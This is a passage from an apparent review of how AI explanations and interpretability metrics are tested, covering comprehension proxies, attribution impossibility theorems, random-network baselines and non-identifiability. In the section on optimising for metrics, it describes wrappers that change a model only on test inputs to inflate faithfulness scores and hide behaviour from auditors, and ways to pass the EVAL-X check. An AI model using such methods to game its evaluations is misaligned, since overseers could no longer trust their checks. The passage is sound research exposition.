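These experiments measured understanding in different ways, and a metric could fail because understanding was measured badly. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) tested the measures of understanding, which they call proxies, in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*.

To compare the proxies with human judgment, they asked five experienced software engineers to rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. All the methods came from real projects and had 18 to 22 lines, so length could not explain much of the difference. The engineers ranked the methods on their own, then read one another's anonymous reasons and revised their rankings, and finally discussed the remaining disagreements online. Some engineers contradicted others on 13 of the 28 pairs of methods in the first round, and on only 4 by the third. They never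 fully agreed, so the researchers averaged their final rankings.

Then 44 computer science students worked on the same methods. For each method, they described what it does, predicted its output for a given input, answered a question about its syntax and rated its difficulty. For example, with a method that checks whether a project name is valid, they predicted what it would return for a given name and said whether a certain value appears in a condition. Arvan and colleagues calculated 14 proxies from the students' times, answers and ratings, and compared each proxy's ranking of the methods with the engineers' ranking, again using Kendall's tau.

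| Proxy | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict the output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to describe what the method does | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the method was | 0.50 |
| Reading time before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correct answers to the syntax question | −0.37 |

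A correlation of 0.86 means that the students' times and the engineers' ranking agreed on 26 of the 28 pairs. Times generally matched the ranking better than correct answers did, which fits Muñoz Barón and colleagues' explanation that people spend longer on harder code. For syntax questions, neither times nor correct answers matched the ranking well, probably because a student can find a word in a method without knowing what the method does.

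With only eight methods, most of these figures are uncertain, and only the top five proxies had correlations statistically different from zero. The engineers' ranking is also subjective. If they judged difficulty by imagining how hard the code would be to trace by hand, a hand-tracing task would naturally agree with their ranking, but it might be a worse measure of whether someone could safely change the code. Still, the pattern was similar when Arvan and colleagues used each engineer's ranking separately.

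If their results hold more widely, they change how some earlier findings should be read. Scalabrino and colleagues asked people about names and the purpose of calls, and timed them until they said they understood. They did not ask anyone to predict an output, so they may have missed metrics that would have correlated with a better proxy for understanding. Muñoz Barón and colleagues' correlation with time is somewhat more credible, because four of the nine experiments behind it used output questions.

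### Comparing two programs instead of scoring one

Arvan and colleagues asked the engineers for a ranking because people find it easier to compare two things than to give each a score. Suppose one reader takes 40 seconds to understand program A and 60 to understand program B, while a slower reader takes 100 and 150. No single time describes how hard A is, but both readers would say that B is harder. Ratings also vary between readers, since one person's 3 out of 5 may mean the same as another's 4. This matters less if each person only has to say which program is easier.

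In *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) tested whether comparisons are also easier for a computer to predict. They trained ten types of model on 12,540 human measurements of 150 pieces of Java code from two earlier studies. Some versions predicted a result for each piece of code, such as its average rating. Others were given two pieces and predicted which was easier to understand, or whether they were about the same.

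The researchers compared each model with the better of two simple strategies, guessing at random or always giving the most common answer. Models that scored one piece at a time often failed to beat this baseline, and their best average improvement over it was 33.4%. Models that compared two pieces, using judgements averaged over many people, beat it in 96.8% of the tests and by up to 159.8%. The results were less consistent when the models predicted an individual developer's judgements.

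Part of this gap may come from the baselines. On one measure of understanding, 48 of 50 methods fell into the same category, so always naming that category is right 96% of the time and leaves almost no room for improvement. Comparisons divide more evenly, which makes their baselines easier to beat. But the gap appeared with all kinds of models and on several measures, so the baselines probably don't explain all of it.

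A manager choosing between two algorithms needs only a good comparison, but Lalor and Guo's suggestion that regulators set a maximum score for loan algorithms would require a score that means the same thing for every algorithm. The software experiments suggest that such a score is unlikely to be found.

### Simple and complex models

Researchers have run similar experiments on models that learn from data. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what a model would output. The models were decision trees, small neural networks and logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and turn the total into a probability. Participants saw the trees as diagrams and the other models as worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and addition. They then predicted the model's output after a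 small change to one input, without blanks for a new calculation.

Slack and colleagues measured complexity by counting the operations the computer performs for a particular input. In a decision tree, each check takes three operations, and reaching the end takes two more. If the loan rule were a tree that checked for a job first, then savings and then a guarantor, it would take 5 operations for an applicant with no job and 11 for one with a job but no savings. Unlike Lalor and Guo's score, the count can therefore differ between two applicants to the same bank.

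Participants took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations rose, and they could not reliably work through the largest networks. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with networks, as most researchers would expect. This is good evidence about simulatability, but the metric counts operations and the task consists of doing them, so more operations mean more chances to make a mistake. A person can also fill in a worksheet correctly without understanding why the model works. The question about a changed input is a better test of understanding, though participants could still see their earlier calculations while answering it.

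Slack and colleagues also describe six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people in each. Participants used sets of rules to work out or check an answer, or to say what would happen if something changed. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts in them and how often conditions were repeated. People took longer with more complex rules, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy. The experiments on code showed much the same pattern. In a smaller study, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 34 people compared two kinds of vehicle controller, small decision trees and neural networks. They rated the trees as easier to simulate and quicker to check.

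People who can predict a model's output may still fail to spot its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. All four versions gave the same predictions for the apartments in the experiment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

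In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten ordinary apartments, then two with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the model that used only two facts were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than others did, and people who could see a model's weights were less likely to correct its mistakes on the two odd apartments.

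The later experiments suggest that this happened because the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, those who could see its weights corrected more of its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. In an unplanned analysis, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than those who saw only a black box.

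This is a problem for any score that depends only on the algorithm. Lalor and Guo's score ignores presentation, but here presentation changed how well people understood the model and whether they noticed its errors. The simpler structure of a two-fact model, compared with an eight-fact one, did help people simulate the model, but where they directed their attention mattered more for catching errors.

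### Predictable but not simple

Popowski tested the opposite possibility, that a very complex algorithm can be easy to predict. The experiment had 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ordering posts in a social media feed, and its hypotheses were also fixed in advance. Each participant saw posts that one algorithm had ranked high or low, without being told how it worked. They practised choosing which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback, and then did the same without feedback.

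One of the predictable algorithms used a large neural network to rank posts by toxicity, and another put the newest posts first. One of the unpredictable algorithms ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation. Counting commas is much simpler than running a neural network by almost any structural measure, but people think of toxicity far more readily than commas. People predicted even the least predictable algorithm that met all three of Popowski's conditions (available, compact and aligned) with 79.6% accuracy. Their accuracy on the most predictable of the other algorithms was 61.6%, and guessing would have given 50%.

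This result depends on hiding the algorithm. If the researchers had told participants to count commas, nearly everyone could have done it, and the toxicity network would have been harder to predict than the comma rule whenever participants disagreed with the network about what is toxic. Popowski measured how well people discover a pattern from examples, while Slack and colleagues measured how well people follow steps they are given. A bank customer who sees only approvals and rejections is in the first situation and an auditor with the bank's rule is in the second, so the same algorithm could be easy for one and hard for the other.

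Popowski's team also decided themselves which algorithms met the conditions, and an independent group might have sorted some of the algorithms differently. The team treated each condition as either met or not met. Alignment is close to the result it is meant to predict, because people who apply an idea just as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly once they have found the idea.

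Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Those whose descriptions matched it completely were right 97.5% of the time. But 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a description that matched the algorithm barely or not at all. For example, someone who believed that a feed ranked posts by retweets could do well even if it ranked them by likes, because popular posts usually have many of both. They would do badly on a post with many likes and few retweets, so a test with only typical cases can make people's understanding look better than it is.

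### What would settle the matter

None of these experiments tested Lalor and Guo's score, and most researchers calculated their metrics on existing experiments or on code they had picked themselves. A convincing test would fix the formula, the graphs and the predictions before anyone collected data, and would use algorithms and groups of readers that were not used to design the score.

A test of Lalor and Guo's score should concentrate on pairs of algorithms that the score and a plain count of operations rank differently, such as twenty unconnected steps (a score of about 54) and a single operation with a load of 5 (about 148). If the score correctly predicted which algorithm was harder in 60% of such pairs, researchers would need about 200 pairs to be reasonably sure that it did better than chance. Arvan and colleagues' eight methods provide only 28 pairs.

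The researchers would also have to give each reader a short test of what they know beforehand, instead of assuming it from an exam syllabus. They could then time how long readers take to predict outputs, including those for unusual inputs, where a rough guess at the rule would fail. Based on the revenue calculation, experts should find the version with two conditions easier than novices find the version with one.

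The product calculation that broke monotonicity would be the most revealing case, because its score is higher for experts than for novices. If experts were at least as fast as novices, researchers would have to drop the rule that people always use their largest schema. They could keep the version with optional schemas and test it next against the number of lines.

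## Whether the measures can pick out one correct explanation

A measure could predict human understanding well and still give its top score to a false explanation, or to several explanations that contradict one another. In the loan example, "job and savings" and "job and guarantor" tied for the best accuracy scores, but the tie did no harm because both are true. Researchers have also found ties between incompatible explanations, and good scores for explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The problem with ties is a lack of identifiability, meaning that the available observations fit more than one explanation.

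### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any attribution method that is complete and linear, a feature's value is not a safe basis for two conclusions about what changing that feature would do. People often use attributions to make such predictions. For example, a rejected applicant may conclude from a positive value for income that earning more would help, and an auditor may conclude from a value of 0 that the model ignores small changes in income.

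Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, with the change in output measured from the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the value it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

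The theorem applies when an input can take a range of values around the applicant's own and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. The theorem does not apply to the loan rule either, because the rule's inputs can only be "yes" or "no".

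The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but get the same attribution. Suppose a bank scores each application, the applicant earns $40,000, and the baseline is someone who earns $20,000.

1. Choose two opposite behaviours near $40,000. In one model the score rises from 0.5 at $35,000 to 0.7 at $45,000, and in the other it falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Both models give 0.6 at $40,000.
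2. Let the score depend on income alone. By linearity, the other inputs can be ignored. By completeness, the value for income is the score at $40,000 minus the score at $20,000.
3. The score at $20,000 is still free. If it is 0.6 in both models, income gets a value of 0 in both. If it is 0.1 in both, income gets 0.5 in both.

Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model the bank uses, so they cannot tell whether a small raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant. They state the result as a limit on every possible rule for reading attributions:

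*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

If the rule is meant to tell falling scores from rising ones, sensitivity is the probability that it correctly classifies a falling score, and specificity is the probability that it correctly classifies a rising one, each taken for the model that makes it lowest. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

Least favourable models might be rare in practice, so the team also trained ten networks on each of eight real data sets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions showed which direction to move an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

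The theorem does not apply to the slope, because the slope does not depend on the baseline. It gives the right answer for small enough changes, but may be wrong about a large raise. A more general solution is to run the model again with different inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs, and the question is whether changing the inputs by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By the team's formula, five random trials detect this sensitivity about 92% of the time for a single input. For ten inputs that change together, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials.

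Despite the theorem, SHAP's values are correct as comparisons with the baseline. A value of 0 is correct in this sense because the bank gives the applicant the same score as someone who earns $20,000, but the applicant wanted to know the effect of a raise. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and suggests giving values to groups of inputs instead.

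### Methods that disagree

For the model with the rising score, the slope at $40,000 is positive, while Integrated Gradients can give income a value of 0. Each number is correct by its own definition. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues studied such conflicts and interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they ran into disagreements between explanations in their daily work.

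*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation answers their question. If the bank's score rose with income up to $50,000 and then fell steeply, both methods could give income a positive value even though a raise to $60,000 would lower the applicant's score.

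### Saliency maps of random networks

Another way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for the method to find. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are feature attributions drawn as pictures, with the important pixels highlighted. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, in a cascade through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot help anyone find a fault in the weights. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slope gives the explanation (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do.

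Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from a network trained on correctly labelled images with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. They measured how similar the maps were in three ways, including how closely they agreed on the ranking of the pixels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data, though these methods did well on other metrics.

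*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the test's result depends on the images. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the right object and differed from those of a random network. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so similar maps are weaker evidence against a method than they seem.

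### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with three random versions. One was the model before training. The other two had random weights of about the same size as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained table that turns tokens into numbers. As a control, the team gave a trained model new random numbers for each token every time it appeared, which left no consistent pattern to explain.

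The team trained autoencoders on each version and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model described what each feature responded to, based on texts where the feature was active. The model then used the description to judge which markings were correct in texts with certain tokens marked. The model's accuracy is a common measure of how interpretable the features are.

Scores for the trained and random versions were often similar, and for the largest model they overlapped. The control scored close to guessing. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest model, and earlier experiments on chess and one-layer language models had also found clear differences. So the measure can sometimes detect learning, but a high score does not establish that a network has learned anything.

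One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find features for single tokens. One such feature responded to the token "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The language model's description, nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, sounds like an abstract concept but is wrong.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, while features of random networks were mostly active on only one or a few tokens. This measure separated trained networks from random ones, which the usual average score did not. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

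### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions should be less likely to support a wrong explanation, because they test an explanation by changing the network itself. Researchers often rotate the activations before swapping values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if they can use any reversible transformation, not just rotations.

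They proved that, under a few further assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, with a perfect score. The inputs must be possible to list one by one, and each layer must keep enough information to tell them all apart. Suitable activations in each layer must be able to produce any output. The network also needs enough units to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the transformation can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs from their activations and supplies new activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts.

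The two-check loan program from earlier does not meet these assumptions, because both of its stored results are "no" for anyone without a job, whatever else they have. No transformation can recover that other information from the stored results, so the false "backup" explanation cannot get a perfect score for this program. Large networks usually keep much more information about their inputs, which makes them easier to match with a false explanation.

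The team tested this in practice. In one task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, says that Kristi gave something away, and stops before naming the recipient. The algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, and answers with the other name. Using a flexible transformation, the team matched this algorithm to random Pythia networks with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. They also matched it to trained networks too small to do the task. In another task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are alike, a flexible transformation reached over 80% on a small random network.

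These transformations had partly learned the task themselves, and their accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, though transformations did generalise to new texts with familiar names. The flexible transformation also failed to match one other algorithm, staying at about 50%, probably because it was too small.

When only rotations were allowed, the scores followed the network's learning more closely. A Pythia model with 410 million weights began to do the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, and the rotation score rose along with its performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that networks store concepts in a form that rotations can find, but they cannot justify this formally. Other research suggests that networks store some concepts in other ways, so a researcher who allows only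 rotations would miss them.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every perfect explanation of networks that had learned their task. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". There are several ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is "yes" but not both, or checking for "yes, no" and for "no, yes" and accepting either.

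The team first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as AND or OR. An average of 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

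The problem grew with network size. When the team increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches between an algorithm and the network rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four tasks.

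These totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count an algorithm that appears in two places in a network as two explanations. They also left out many larger circuits, which would have raised the totals. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, so it is unclear how far the result extends. But the team found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem also occurs beyond the tiniest networks.

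### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. With so many measurements, some will match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of networks are also estimates from limited data, and separates four ways they can fail:

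| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the data sample or random settings | Statistical corrections and a stated margin of uncertainty |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Reporting the remaining error, and trying other kinds |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Fewer permitted explanations or more revealing questions |
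| Mismatch | The measurement is about something other than the claim | Comparison with random networks and other baselines |

An explanation can be non-identifiable for two reasons. There may be too little evidence to choose between explanations (underspecification), as when an attribution of 0 fits both a rising and a falling score. The network may also contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behavior (overdetermination). Collecting more data of the same kind solves neither problem.

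The proposed remedy starts with stating which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. Each explanation then has an error:

*error = average difference between the explanation's answers and the network's*

If the questions are about interchange interventions and each answer counts as right or wrong, an explanation's error is 1 minus its interchange-intervention accuracy. The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

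They should also compare the result with what the same method finds in random networks:

*p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tested)*

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to probes, which are simple models trained to read a property off a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random versions. For these properties, much of what the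 probes found was probably already in the words themselves.

Another probe used a Pythia model to predict the locations of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation in location from the token embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the network had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

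### How to deal with ties

A comparison with random networks can show that an explanation is worthless, but it cannot show which of two explanations is correct when both pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of overdetermination, adapted here as a loan program. The program copies the answer to "Do you have a job?" into two cells, A and B, and approves the loan if either cell contains "yes".

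Suppose a researcher tests each explanation by setting the cells it leaves out to "no". Cell A alone, cell B alone, and the two together each reproduce every decision. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help the researcher choose between A and B, because they are equally simple. It even rules out the explanation with both cells.

A more revealing test is to set A to "yes" for an applicant without a job. The program approves the loan, but the explanation "only B matters" predicts a rejection. The same test on B refutes "only A matters", so only the explanation with both cells fits the results. Richer interventions are thus the main answer to overdetermination. In this example, though, the researcher knew which cells to change. In a large network, a backup mechanism may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the intervention that reveals it. Méloux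 and colleagues' two algorithms both had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, so that measure could not distinguish them.

Simplicity is more useful against underspecification, where too many explanations are allowed. For example, limiting the transformations to rotations prevents a lookup table from being mistaken for a discovery, but only works if the restriction suits the network. Méloux and colleagues also question rejecting a completely different explanation because it involves one more unit, and in their experiments simplicity never narrowed the candidates to one explanation. The explanatory virtues discussed earlier could break some ties, but not one between explanations as similar as A and B.

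Some researchers reply that ties do not matter if the explanations are useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Usefulness does not show which explanation is correct, but some questions can be answered without knowing that. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" give the same prediction for every applicant, so either is enough for someone deciding whether to apply. A programmer who wants the bank to stop considering jobs could not rely on either, because if one cell were cleared, the other would still determine the decision.

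A small raise would help the applicant under one of the two income models and hurt under the other. Neither a simpler attribution nor a more precise estimate of the same attribution would tell the applicant which model the bank uses. The bank could find out by running its model again with a slightly higher income.

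## Whether the measures still work when people optimise for them

Most tests of these measures so far have used explanations that nobody had tuned to score well. But developers compare methods by their scores and publish the ones that score best, and some now train directly on a score. Optimising this way can break the link between a high score and a good explanation (Goodhart's law), for at least three reasons. The metric may test the model on unnatural inputs, where a developer can change its behaviour without affecting ordinary use. It may reward a side effect that usually accompanies good explanations but can also appear without them. Or it may reward something that is easy to produce without knowing how the model works.

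### Changing the model only during the test

To measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, researchers run a model on a text without the highlighted words and on the highlighted words alone. Neither looks like ordinary text. Hsia and colleagues used this to raise the scores of a film review classifier without improving its explanations:

1. For each review in the training data, they made two extra texts. One contained only the highlighted words, which were the top 10% according to the explanation method, and the other contained the rest.
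2. They trained another network to tell whether a text is a complete review, a set of highlighted words or a remainder. For incomplete texts, it also had to tell which label the classifier had given the complete review.
3. They put both networks in a wrapper. For a complete review, the wrapper passes on the classifier's answer. For highlighted words, it reports 100% confidence in the original label, and for a remainder it reports 0%.

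Suppose the classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The wrapper lowers the 40% to 0%, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. If the wrapper always identifies the type of text correctly, the two scores add up to 1, the highest possible total.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, unwrapped | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Both scores, unwrapped | Both scores, wrapped |
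|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The classifier did exactly as well on complete reviews as before, and the highlights were the same. On two of the four other datasets, its performance fell by up to 1.5 points. Yet random highlights with the wrapper scored 0.77, about twice as much as LIME, the best method without the wrapper. Comprehensiveness rose more than sufficiency because it had more room to rise. Without the highlighted words, the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average.

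This trick would not work on the loan rule if the test replaces removed answers with "no", because any combination of answers could come from a real applicant. A wrapper that changed the decision for someone with a job and no savings would also change it for real applicants with those answers. The bank could use the trick if the test left removed answers blank and real applicants always filled in the whole form.

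Hsia and colleagues do not regard optimising for a metric as cheating, since benchmarks exist to encourage it. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark, took real advances in computer vision. Their objection is that developers can do well on these explanation metrics without any advance. A developer who simply trained a model to raise both scores might get similar behaviour without intending it. (Others have used wrappers to hide discrimination from auditors, which a later section covers.)

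### Scores that are easy to earn

Some systems select a few words or punctuation marks from a text and then classify the text from that selection alone. If a developer trains both steps together, the first step can determine the label and signal it to the second through what it selects. For example, it could select a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The classifier could then tell the label from the punctuation mark, but the mark would not explain why the review was positive or negative.

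Researchers designed the EVAL-X metric to catch this. A separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked reviews with their correct labels, predicts the label from the highlighted words. Both kinds of review contain full stops and commas, so the evaluator should predict poorly from punctuation. Hsia and colleagues counted a system as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the system's own.

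They passed this test with a code made of ordinary words. For each prediction, they highlighted the ten words in the review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the system's 92.5% to pass. Someone with access to the evaluator needs to highlight only one word, because they can try each word until the evaluator gives the label they want. The highlights would be the same for any other classifier that gave the same answer, so they carry no information about how this one works, even though words typical of a label may well have influenced it.

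One test of language models that explain their own answers has a similar weakness. The tester changes part of the input and, if the answer changes too, checks whether the explanation mentions the changed part. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score on any dataset by always mentioning the changed part. A bank's model could do this by repeating the whole application form in every explanation. The paper calls a metric gameable if a model can score well even though its explanations mention influential changes no more often than irrelevant ones.

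With images, the equivalent is to highlight most of the picture. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, compared two explanations of how a network recognised a handwritten digit. One highlighted about 25% of the image and the other about 89%, including parts the network clearly did not use. Both got almost the same scores on the usual tests, which restore or delete pixels in order of importance, and the larger region was slightly ahead when pixels were restored (0.986 against 0.981). On the score that Singh and colleagues propose, which subtracts the highlighted share of the image, the smaller region gets 0.617 and the larger one −0.019.

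Singh and colleagues then trained a small network to produce explanations that do well on an approximation of this score. On the digits, it beat five existing methods on all the older metrics too. On small everyday photos, it did best on the new score and when pixels were restored, but four of the five existing methods did better when pixels were deleted. Singh and colleagues suggest that these photos contain several regions that are each enough for the network being explained, so deleting one leaves the others.

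The new score also depends on a cut-off for what counts as highlighted, and the recommended cut-off is the one that gives the highest score. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) warns that faithfulness metrics have at least three adjustable settings. A developer may therefore be able to improve a result by changing the settings instead of the explanations.

### When searching for a high score works

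Zhou and Shah asked why researchers invent explanation methods and then score them, instead of searching directly for the explanation with the best score. They tried this on a classifier of sentences from film reviews. The average sentence has 19 words, and there are about 10¹⁷ ways to rank 19 words by importance, too many to check. Their search tries each word in first place, then each remaining word in second place, and so on, keeping only the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. It optimised a combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every number of removed or restored words.

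| Measure | Search | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.578 | 0.006 |
| Decisions that flip without the top word | 25.0% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 3.4% |
| Share of words to remove before the decision flips (lower is better) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 36.1% | 72.3% |
| Match with the effect of removing each word alone | 0.438 | 0.527 | 0.369 | 0.004 |
| Steady rise in confidence as words return | 0.423 | 0.342 | 0.458 | 0.599 |

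The search beat the existing methods on the measure it optimised, and it also did well on most of the other measures. Even a search that kept only one ranking at each step beat LIME on the optimised measure and was about 12 times faster.

Random rankings scored best on the last measure because it is flawed. It restores words from least to most important and rewards a steady rise in the classifier's confidence. Words that count against the prediction, such as "boring" in a favourable review, rank lowest and so come back first. With a good ranking, confidence therefore falls before it rises, while a random order gives a fairly steady rise. Some researchers avoid this by leaving out words with negative values, but then a developer can subtract the same amount from every value until only the top word is left, which usually gives a perfect score.

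Zhou and Shah also checked whether the searched rankings worked only because of quirks in the classifier. They shuffled the rankings with random noise, which should quickly ruin any that depended on such quirks. The searched rankings got worse slightly faster than the others on some measures, but they still scored better on the measure the search targeted, even after many words had changed places.

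These results are compatible with Hsia and colleagues' exploit, in which a wrapper changes the model but not the highlights. The search changes the highlights for a fixed model, so an explanation can score well only if it highlights words whose removal changes the output. Removal scores are therefore safer for comparing explanations of one model than for comparing models. However, every measure in the table involves removing or restoring words, so a good result on several of them is only limited evidence that the explanations are faithful.

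### Sparsity as a target

Developers of sparse autoencoders have to optimise a proxy from the start, because nobody has a list of a network's true features. The usual training objective is to minimise

*reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity*

The developer chooses λ, and a higher value leads to fewer active features. Features that each stand for one concept tend to give sparse descriptions, but training can also make descriptions sparser by making the features worse.

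*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this happens, called feature absorption. Suppose a network represents both "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". Ideally, the autoencoder would have a feature for each, and both would be active on "short". But "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can build that information into the "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active feature instead of two.

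An autoencoder also learned absorbed features from artificial data in which one concept was present 25% of the time and another 5% of the time, always together with the first. If each concept had its own feature, an average of 0.30 features would be active. Absorption lowers the average to 0.25, because the general feature switches off whenever the specific one is active. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly.

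The team found the same pattern in an autoencoder for Gemma 2, a Google language model. One feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much less likely to name S as the word's first letter. After the team removed the component of this feature that represented "starts with S", switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

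Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds made by others, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Someone who looked at typical examples of the "starts with S" feature would think they understood it, without knowing which words it misses. The researchers warn that a feature meant to track deception could have similar gaps.

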